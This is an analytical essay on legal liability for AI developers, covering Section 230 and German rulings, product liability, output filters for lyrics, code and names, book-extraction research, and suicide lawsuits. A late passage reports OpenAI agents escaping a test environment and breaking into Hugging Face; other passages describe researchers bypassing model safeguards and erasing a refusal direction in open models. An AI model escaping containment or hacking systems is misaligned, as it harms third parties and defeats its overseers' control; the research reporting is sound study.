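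Judge Richard Seeborg decided *Suddeth* and *Bouck* on the same day in March 2026. Both cases concerned fake investment ads for Chinese penny stocks. The *Suddeth* plaintiffs complained that Meta had amplified the ads, which Seeborg treated as spreading someone else's fraud. The *Bouck* plaintiffs said Meta's AI tool had generated some of the ads' text and images. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced those words without the scammers' input, but held that the words were still Meta's creation.

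Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the *Bouck* plaintiffs got past Section 230 but still lost. If Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares, the dispute belonged under federal securities law, which barred the plaintiffs' state-law claims.

Chatbot companies have avoided testing the immunity. Character.AI did not claim it when a mother sued over her son's suicide, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in 2025 without it. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, and the judge found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that such defendants have little reason to risk a bad precedent when they can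 win on other grounds.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court argument that Section 230's immunity would not cover chatbots, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, shares that view, according to Reason, though neither opinion binds a court.

Whether immunity covers an AI system may depend on how the system produces its text. Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argued in 2023, in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, that the immunity question is closely tied to the technical details of a model's design. Suppose someone asks a search assistant about a restaurant. If the assistant quotes a customer's review that mentions rats, the customer provided the information. If it writes, without any source, that inspectors closed the kitchen, only the assistant's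 developer can have provided that information.

A paraphrase falls in between. Developers may argue that their models only remix what other people wrote, but Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* contends that this argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false claim did not exist before the chatbot produced it. That seems right for outright inventions, but it doesn't settle what happens when a model turns "a customer says she saw a rat" into "the restaurant has rats".

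Even a company with a good Section 230 defence may now have to spend more to use it. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to apply the immunity (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). A company in that position may have to go through the whole case before it can appeal, so it has more reason to settle or change the feature.

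### The German ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court has given a much clearer answer under German law. In January 2026, a Google search for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam" returned an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its links. The overview began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also connected the publisher with companies accused of trapping people in subscriptions. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first article cited did not mention the publisher.

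On 28 May the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop repeating most of these claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts normally hold a search engine liable for what it links to only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to extend that rule to the AI Overview, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The overview had its own wording and structure, and above all it contained claims that no source had made, so the publisher would have had nobody to sue over them if Google were not responsible.

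Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that a reader may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that an answer everyone had to check would be much less useful. It also noted that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. This gives engineers a reason to add an automatic check that each claim appears in a cited page.

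Google can appeal the ruling, and the judges left open whether a developer might be liable only after a complaint, because the publisher had already complained. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That describes an accurate summary reasonably well, but not a claim that appears on none of the cited pages.

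Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have also accepted that companies can be liable for what their AI systems write, though under different laws. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could set a common rule nationwide.

### What the Cox ruling does for AI developers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a pop song and infringes the song's copyright by selling T-shirts printed with them. Under the Cox ruling, the developer is liable for contributing to that infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored the service to it. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringements.

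Vicarious liability still depends on supervision and profit. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can supervise users much more closely than an internet provider can. Cox escaped vicarious liability because it charged a flat monthly fee, but a developer that charges for every word its model produces may find it harder to argue that it doesn't profit from infringement.

Cox does not protect a company that infringes copyright itself. The developer's own computers produced the lyrics, so the song's owner can claim that the developer copied them directly. The developer might answer, as Cablevision did, that its equipment responded automatically and the customer made the copy. That argument is stronger when the user asked for the lyrics by name than when the user asked for a love poem and received the lyrics instead.

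Training is an even clearer example of direct copying, since the developer copies books and articles before anyone uses the model. It therefore can't blame a user and usually relies on fair use. The copyright safe harbour for hosts has a similar gap, because it covers material stored at a user's direction, and a passage that a model has memorised wasn't stored that way.

### Is a chatbot a product?

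If a court treats a chatbot as a product, injured people can argue that its design was defective without having to show that its words were unlawful, and Section 230 and the First Amendment become less relevant. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that American courts have mostly applied product law to individual software features, but identifies one decision that treated a whole chatbot as a product.

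That decision came in the Character.AI suicide case in May 2025. Judge Anne Conway allowed product claims over defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that early stage, to rule that the chatbot's output was speech. Her distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because it mostly produces words. A missing age check is clearly design, but a tendency to agree with everything a distressed user says could be design or expression.

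Congress could settle the question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over the harm those systems cause, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are strictly liable for injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data. The directive does not cover harm to reputation, so it would not have helped the publisher in Munich.

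Suppose an app uses AI to recommend insulin doses, and a patient who follows its advice ends up in hospital. She has to show that the app was defective and that the defect injured her, which is difficult if she can't examine the model. Once she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the app was defective if the company refuses, if the app obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury.

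Even after disclosure, the model may be too complex for the claimant to prove her case. If so, she needs to show only that a defect was likely, and the company then has to rebut the presumption that there was one. A developer with good test records can do that much more easily, so the directive encourages record-keeping without specifying which records to keep.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after they sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was under the manufacturer's control. This is close to the continuing duty that Picker proposed for products that companies can change remotely.

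### Quoting sources instead of writing answers

A developer worried about false statements could build a system that finds relevant passages and displays them verbatim. In the United States, this would strengthen the developer's claim to Section 230 protection. In Germany, the system would look more like an ordinary search engine.

Some lawyers already recommend designs along these lines. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) says platforms that want the strongest claim to immunity should keep hosting separate from generating, label what AI has written, and avoid prompts and default settings that steer the output according to its content. This advice shows that the immunity could influence design, but not that any large developer has followed it. Google did the opposite when it put AI-written answers above links that carried much less legal risk, evidently because it thought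 the answers were worth the added risk.

Copyright law also discourages quotation. Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, and a system that displays long passages may infringe more often than one that paraphrases them. A developer that replaces its summaries with quotations may therefore swap one kind of lawsuit for another. Short quotations with links would reduce both risks, but the more a product relies on them, the more it works like an ordinary search engine.

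A court could also hold a developer responsible for which quotations its system selects. If a system quotes only the one bad review out of 500, it gives a false impression even though someone else wrote the review. In the TikTok case, the Third Circuit treated a personalised recommendation as the platform's own expression, and that reasoning could also apply to the selection of quotations.

### Training in another country

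Copyright law is territorial, so a developer might avoid one country's rules by training its model in another. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

Getty argued instead that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim over generated images that contained its watermark. Smith later gave Getty permission to appeal the ruling on the weights.

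The case shows that training abroad can defeat a claim, but not that Stability trained abroad for that reason. Developers train where they can get enough computing power, and Getty could also sue Stability in the United States. A company mainly concerned with copyright would have had more reason to choose Japan or Singapore, which have broad statutory exceptions for analysing copyrighted works by computer.

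Lawmakers can close this route by regulating the sale of the model. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and its preamble says the requirement should apply wherever the training took place. Courts can also find that the model itself contains copies. A week after the Getty ruling, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies under German law. If higher courts agree, a developer that offers such a model in Germany will gain little from training it elsewhere.

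### Releasing the weights

A developer that releases open weights gives up the ability to supervise users or switch the model off, which makes vicarious liability unlikely. Gnutella's programmers similarly avoided the control that had made Napster liable.

The EU directive's protection is more explicit. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a model for anyone to use would normally qualify. A company would not if it supplied the model in exchange for money, or for personal data that it used for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether a company qualifies when it gives away a model to attract customers to a paid service. Some open-weights licences also restrict who may use the model, which may rule out the exemption, because the directive describes open-source software as something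 people can freely use, change and pass on.

Someone usually remains liable even when the exemption applies. If a toy company builds a free model into a talking doll, the company is liable for any defect in the model. The exemption can therefore move liability from a large developer to a small manufacturer that may be unable to pay.

There is no good public evidence that a major developer has released weights to avoid liability, though a company would be unlikely to disclose that motive. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open weights, saying that these strengthen cyber defence and increase transparency, according to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Releasing weights also brings developers users and outside improvements, which would be enough reason to do it even without protection from liability.

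Releasing weights could even increase a developer's risk in a negligence case, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall or repair the model. An American court could ask whether a careful company would have released that model at all, given what its tests had shown. This would resemble Picker's suggestion that a company that gives up control should face a tougher test.

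### Agents that act through the user's account

The best example of architecture protecting an AI developer comes from a dispute over online shopping. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. When a user asks for toilet paper, the assistant sends a screenshot of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

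Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products off Amazon's site, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This is the main federal hacking law, and it punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August 2026. The court reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that Perplexity's AI assistant is a tool. Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the court concluded that the user was the person accessing Amazon. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

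Nothing in the public accounts of the case suggests that Perplexity chose this design to avoid the hacking law. The design also has an obvious practical advantage, because shoppers are often already logged in to Amazon in their own browsers. Perplexity did refuse to send a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. That suggests it wanted to avoid being blocked, but doesn't show that it planned its servers around the statute.

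Later developers may design more deliberately to avoid liability. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) tells AI companies that designs in which the user's device contacts the website are less likely to raise hacking concerns. An agent that contacts websites from the developer's servers may not get the same protection. Aereo, which built its antennas to fit the Cablevision decision, is a warning against relying too heavily on one ruling. The Ninth Circuit said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and websites can still sue for breach of their terms of service.

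The ruling leaves a gap when an agent does something its user never wanted. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user did not ask for copying, the developer did not know about it, and nobody can sue the software. They propose that courts treat the goals a system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had as evidence of whether the people behind it were at fault.

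In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it could not point to an outside user as Perplexity had. But Techdirt reports that commentators generally thought the hacking law was unlikely to apply, partly because no human had decided to break in. A law that requires intent gives developers little reason to prevent break-ins that their agents carry out without being told to.

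Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, raised this problem at a Senate hearing on 30 September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm thought consumer protection law and ordinary state injury law could apply to some of these incidents, and he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a milder bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, by 1 October. It would amend the hacking law to cover operators who use agents recklessly. According to 葉, developers would be liable, in both civil and criminal cases, if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. This is close to a negligence rule, so it would probably lead developers to contain agents better and keep more test records. Strict liability might instead lead some developers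 to withdraw their most capable agents.

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would require certain agents to act with the care of a prudent person and to keep real-time records of what they do for the user (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not say when an agent's promise legally binds its user. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

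These bills face political resistance. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing stressed competition with China. The day before the hearing, President Trump had announced voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, which he called "morally binding". If Congress passed the Hawley–Murphy bill, a developer sued over a break-in could no longer defend itself simply by showing that the user's computer, not its own, had contacted the victim. The court would also consider what the developer had done to stop the agent.

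## Will filters on AI output become permanent?

The old legal protections mostly don't cover claims over text that a developer's own model wrote, so a developer that fears such claims has good reason to check the text before the user sees it. It can do this with an output filter, a separate program that stops or changes what the model has produced. A filter differs from a refusal, in which the model itself turns down the request. Developers can add or remove a filter without retraining the model, so they can easily adopt one when someone sues and drop it when the threat has passed.

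### What each kind of filter can catch

The simplest filters compare a model's answer with known text or code. The developer cuts each protected work into short overlapping passages, converts every passage into a number and stores the numbers in an index. The filter converts the answer into numbers the same way and checks whether any of them are in the index. This method is fast and rarely matches two different passages, but it can find only works that someone has put in the index.

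The developer also has to decide how long a matching passage must be before the filter blocks it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reports that researchers who study memorisation (a model's ability to reproduce its training data nearly word for word) usually require a match of about 37 words. A filter with that threshold would rarely block an ordinary sentence, but it would miss a 20-word chorus. A five-word threshold would catch the chorus, but it would also block many answers containing common phrases such as "at the end of the day".

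A filter that looks only for exact matches can also miss text with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with a few small changes. A court could find that the altered passage infringes copyright, because infringement doesn't require an exact copy. A filter can look for near matches too, but it then needs more computing power and raises more false alarms.

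A classifier is a second model that estimates how likely a prompt or an answer is to belong to some category, such as requests for song lyrics. It doesn't need an index, and the developer blocks anything above a chosen score. Classifiers can recognise a request in wording that wasn't in their training data, and can stop it before the main model writes anything. But they can't identify who owns a text, because the words of a song from 1850, which anyone may copy, look much like the words of a new one.

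Fingerprints of sound and images work as they do in YouTube's Content ID. An image filter might shrink a picture and record its pattern of light and dark, so that a resized copy produces nearly the same fingerprint. Fingerprinting will usually miss a new drawing of a famous cartoon character, or a new song that imitates a singer's voice, because neither copies an existing file.

The crudest filter is a list of blocked names. It blocks every exact match, including references to other people with the same name.

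### Why most blocked answers can be lawful

Suppose a model produces a million answers, of which 100 infringe copyright. A filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 95 infringing answers and about 5,000 lawful ones, so under 2% of the blocked answers infringe. The share is this small despite the low error rate because lawful answers outnumber infringing ones by almost 10,000 to one.

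The developer would have to cut the share of lawful answers blocked by mistake from 0.5% to about one in 10,500 for even half of the blocked answers to be infringing. Checking fewer answers is easier. Suppose 1,000 of the million answers respond to requests for lyrics, including 80 of the 100 infringing ones. A filter with the same error rates that checks only those 1,000 would block 76 infringing answers and about five lawful ones. It would miss 24 infringing answers instead of five, but nearly 5,000 users would get lawful answers that the broader filter would have blocked.

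A developer may still prefer the broad filter. If each wrongly blocked answer costs ten cents in lost goodwill, the broad filter costs about $5.26 for every infringing answer it catches, not counting the cost of running it. That is worth paying if at least one infringing answer in 142 would lead to the ordinary minimum award of $750. Web hosts over-block after copyright notices for much the same reason.

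### The agreement on song lyrics

Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that its model Claude reproduced their lyrics. The complaint listed 500 songs. The next month the publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The two sides settled part of that request in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025.

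Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against infringing output and to apply consistent ones to new models and products. It may change or replace any part of them as long as they don't become materially less effective, so the agreement protects a level of performance rather than a particular filter. If the publishers report that lyrics are getting through, Anthropic must investigate and say in writing how and when it will fix the problem, or that it won't. The court can enforce the agreement, in which Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing.

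The agreement did not settle the dispute over training. Lee later denied the publishers' request for an injunction on that point, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2025). A critic quoted in *What Anthropic's deal with music publishers does and doesn't do* argued that the deal drew attention away from training on lyrics without consent.

The parties to the lawsuit disagree about whether it caused the filter. The publishers say Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). They also quote its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is illegal. Anthropic replies that it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against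 the music publishers* (2026)). Even on Anthropic's account, the lawsuit may have prompted the improvements, and the agreement certainly made the filter harder to remove.

The case has since narrowed. In October 2025 Lee let the publishers pursue secondary liability claims over what users did with Claude. Anthropic says the publishers dropped those claims the night before its brief of 20 April 2026, less than four weeks after the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. That ruling probably contributed, since it made such claims much harder to win.

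The remaining question is who makes the copy when Claude writes out a lyric. Anthropic argues that the user who asks for the lyric is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' agents prompted many of the outputs in dispute. If Lee agrees, American developers will have much less legal reason to filter lyrics. If she holds that Anthropic makes the copy, developers that don't filter them will be taking a large risk.

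Lee heard arguments twice in October 2026. At the first hearing she suggested that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At the second she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). A ruling that allowed mash-ups but not close copies would suit matching filters, which can block a copied verse and let a new one through. In November a California judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 other songs but let the publishers try again (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

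### GitHub's filter for matching code

Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, suggests lines of code as a programmer types. Soon after its preview in 2021, users posted examples of it reproducing well-known code. In June 2022 GitHub added a setting that compares a suggestion of about 150 characters and the surrounding code against public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if there is a match. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI that November.

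The lawsuit therefore can't have caused the filter, though fear of being sued may have. GitHub also had to reassure customers, because a company that unknowingly copies open-source code may break the code's licence. The filter looked for exact matches, so it could miss near copies. In October 2022 the computer scientist Tim Davis complained that Copilot had produced large chunks of his code with the filter on, and a Copilot engineer replied that the code was similar but different.

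The programmers then tried to use the filter against GitHub, arguing that a user who left it off might see an identical match of 150 characters. Judge Jon Tigar rejected the argument because they had not identified a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy", according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. If he had accepted it, developers would have had a reason not to offer optional filters, much as a device maker may avoid a redesign that injured patients could use against it in court.

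On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claims that Copilot had removed copyright information (PayAuthors, *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports*, 2026). Copilot is now a useful test of lock-in, because the main lawsuit has weakened but Microsoft's indemnity still requires many customers who build their own coding tools to block or label output that matches existing code. GitHub has already added labelling as an alternative to blocking. A label shows programmers where the code came from and lets them decide whether to use it. This is useful even to programmers who will never face a lawsuit, so labelling seems more likely to last than blocking.

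### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. He had in fact helped expose the bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor who had written about a sexual harassment accusation that ChatGPT had made up against him.

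Given these complaints, defamation is the most likely reason for the two blocks, although OpenAI did not explain why it imposed them. Privacy law may explain other blocks, since Europeans can ask a company to correct or delete their personal data. OpenAI removed the block on one name, David Mayer, which it said a tool had flagged by mistake.

A name block prevents all true statements about a person along with the false ones. ChatGPT could not describe Hood's role in exposing the bribery or help anyone write a letter to a different Brian Hood. An outsider could also interrupt ChatGPT by hiding a blocked name in an image. Checking each claim against a cited source, as the Munich ruling on Google's overviews encourages, would avoid most of these problems, so developers have good reason to replace name blocks with such checks when they can.

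### When the model itself is the copy

A Munich court treated memorised lyrics as copies in a case that GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, won against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. The case concerned nine song lyrics, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a form users could reproduce. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on equipment in Germany (HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*). OpenAI appealed the following month, according to MME (2026).

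Under this reasoning, filters are necessary but may not be enough. A filter can stop ChatGPT from displaying a lyric, but the lyric remains in the model's weights. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says compliance may require several measures at once, including filters, licences and retraining for later versions.

American courts have not decided whether a model can be a copy of its training data. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find a copy only of works that people can extract fairly easily. They suggest that good guardrails could help even for those works, because a court might treat a copy that nobody can practically extract as too trivial to count. This argument would extend existing law, and they acknowledge research showing that defendants who argue triviality usually lose. If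 it succeeded, a filter would protect a developer from claims over the model as well as its answers.

Open models would not get the same protection, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filter. Each download might also count as a new copy of whatever the model has memorised, so Lemley and Cooper think the potential damages may be greater for open models.

### How much text researchers recovered

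In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether four commercial models would reproduce books despite their safeguards. These were their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the book recovered nearly word for word |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
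| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The figures can't be used to rank the models, since the researchers used different settings for each. They are also unusually high, as most attempts on the eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, and GPT-4.1 then refused to continue after the first chapter. The safeguards therefore made copying harder without reliably preventing it. All four models are now several generations old, so newer filters may perform better.

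Tests on models without filters show how much memorised text a filter would have to catch. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised some popular books about ten times more heavily than the researchers' worst-case estimates. Yet Lemley and Cooper report that many models do not reproduce any significant part of many other books in their training data, even after thousands of attempts.

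Some higher estimates are doubtful. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that models with extra training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that the figure includes matches as short as five words, some of which may be coincidences or repeated from the prompt. He accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. Cooper worked on all the other studies described here, so independent measurements would be valuable, particularly now that people planning lawsuits want to cite such figures.

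### AI music behind a wall

The three major record companies sued the AI song generators Suno and Udio in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and Warner followed in November, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for 'next-generation' AI music platform*. Until then, Udio users could download their songs and post them anywhere. Universal and Udio announced that Udio would keep new creations in a "walled garden" and add fingerprinting and filtering while it prepared a licensed service. Songs made on the new service will also stay inside it (Electronic Groove's *UMG and Udio resolve lawsuit, announce AI music platform for 2026*).

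Liability very probably caused this redesign, since it came with the settlement and few customers would have asked to lose their downloads. The licence now gives Udio another reason to keep blocking downloads, because Universal would have less to gain from a service whose songs competed with its own on Spotify.

Suno also settled with Warner in November 2025. On 9 September 2026 it launched models trained on licensed music and said it would retire all its earlier ones, as the settlement required (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). The new models add fingerprints and watermarks, hidden signals that identify a song as Suno's (ArtistDirect, 2026, *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs*). Universal and Sony sued over these models within days, alleging that Suno had found a roundabout way to train on their music without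 a licence (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*), a complaint that an output filter can't settle.

### What could replace filters

A model that had memorised nothing would hardly need a filter for copied text. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, since a model learns a passage more thoroughly each time it sees it. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that removing duplicates made models produce memorised text about ten times less often. But a famous lyric appears on thousands of pages with small differences in spelling and layout, and software that removes only close matches will leave many of the copies.

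Developers can also change how they train the model. One method, goldfish loss, leaves some word fragments out of the calculation that teaches the model to predict what comes next, and leaves out the same ones whenever the passage recurs. Suppose it leaves out 12 fragments in a passage of 50, and the model has an even chance of guessing each one from context. The model's chance of getting all 12 right is one in 4,096. But it may still produce a version with a few wrong words, which could infringe.

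Lemley and Cooper doubt that developers can eliminate memorisation or reliably remove a work from a finished model, and warn that trying may damage the model in other ways. Even finding the memorised works takes a lot of computation. One of their studies used more than a year of processor time to test about 0.1% of the books in a single collection. A developer can filter output without first finding which works the model has memorised. If a songwriter complains, the developer can add the song to the filter's index within a week, whereas retraining the model might take months.

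Licences make copying lawful for the works they cover, but no developer can negotiate with everyone whose writing is on the web. In music, where a few companies own much of the catalogue, the licences came with more filtering. Cleaner training and more licences will probably reduce the need for filters without eliminating it.

### Filters that serve other purposes

Developers would run some filters even if nobody could sue them. A chatbot that praised a massacre or explained how to make a nerve agent would badly damage its developer's reputation. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, classifiers aimed mainly at chemical weapons cut the success rate of attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised computing costs by about 24%, a large expense if their only purpose was to protect against lawsuits that nobody had yet brought.

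Reputation is a much weaker explanation for filters on lyrics, because a chatbot that withholds lyrics looks less useful to most people who ask for them. Blocks on names and Udio's walled garden also make those products worse for customers, so liability is the best explanation for all three designs.

A developer that already checks every answer for dangerous material can add a category for copyrighted lyrics at little extra cost. A copyright filter could therefore outlast the legal threat because nobody gains much by removing it.

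### Forecast to December 2031

The table applies the four tests of persistence. The percentages are rough judgements of how likely each filter is to remain common among large providers five years from now.

| Filter | Large sunk costs | Required by contracts or insurers | Earns its own money | Expected standard | Chance it remains common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints in licensed music services | Some | Yes | Yes, by making licences possible | Nearly | 90% |
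| Filters for copied text and lyrics | No | Yes | No | Partly, in Germany | 85% |
| Code matching that blocks or labels | No | Yes | No | No | 70% |
| Blocks on individual names | No | No | No | No | 15% |

The figure for copied-text filters is higher than their scores on the four tests alone would justify, because these filters cost little to run alongside safety filters. Their survival would therefore be weak evidence that the tests work. Name blocks are a better check, because they pass none of the tests but cost almost nothing to keep. If they are still common in 2031, low running costs matter more than the tests imply.

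Judge Lee's decision could change the forecast most. If she rules that users make the copies, and the Ninth Circuit agrees, the chance that filters for copied text become permanent would fall to perhaps 60%, and most of the remaining reasons to keep them would come from safety systems and European law. If the appeal courts uphold the Munich ruling, filters will become close to compulsory in Germany, but developers will also come under pressure to stop models from memorising lyrics at all. An early sign that filters are in decline would be Microsoft or OpenAI dropping the filter conditions from its indemnity, since either company would probably do that before switching off its own filters.

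## Will refusals, warnings and age checks become permanent?

Filters for lyrics and code protect people whose work a model might copy. Users and their families have brought claims over suicides, delusions and bad medical advice. Developers have responded by changing when a model refuses, adding warnings and crisis referrals, and trying to identify users who are children.

### How a refusal differs from the other safeguards

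A refusal comes from the model's own training, unlike an output filter. A newly built language model only predicts likely text, so it would continue a request for a poison recipe about as readily as a request for a soup recipe. Its developer then writes a policy on what it should refuse and trains it on example conversations that follow the policy. Next, the model produces several answers to each request, a human or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

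The result is a tendency to refuse, which can err in both directions. A model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer program, yet answer a dangerous question if the user says it is for a novel. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Users can also remove refusals from open models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found a single pattern of internal activity behind refusals in each of 13 open models. Erasing that pattern mostly stopped the models from refusing.

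With a warning, a company alerts users to a risk but still gives them the answer. A crisis referral gives a helpline number to someone who mentions suicide, and the conversation may continue. An age check concerns the user rather than the request, and lets a company apply stricter rules to children. A company can delete a warning from its website in minutes, but changing a refusal usually requires retraining the model.

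### The injury suits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of talking to one of them. In May 2025, Judge Conway dismissed Garcia's claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of her other claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Google and Character.AI's two founders remained defendants. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, considered the ruling on the founders especially notable. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design was defective.

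Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nothing ended the conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

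OpenAI replied that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). A crisis referral can therefore be evidence for the defence even when it failed to help the user. The Raines could answer that after a hundred unsuccessful referrals, OpenAI should have known it needed to do something else.

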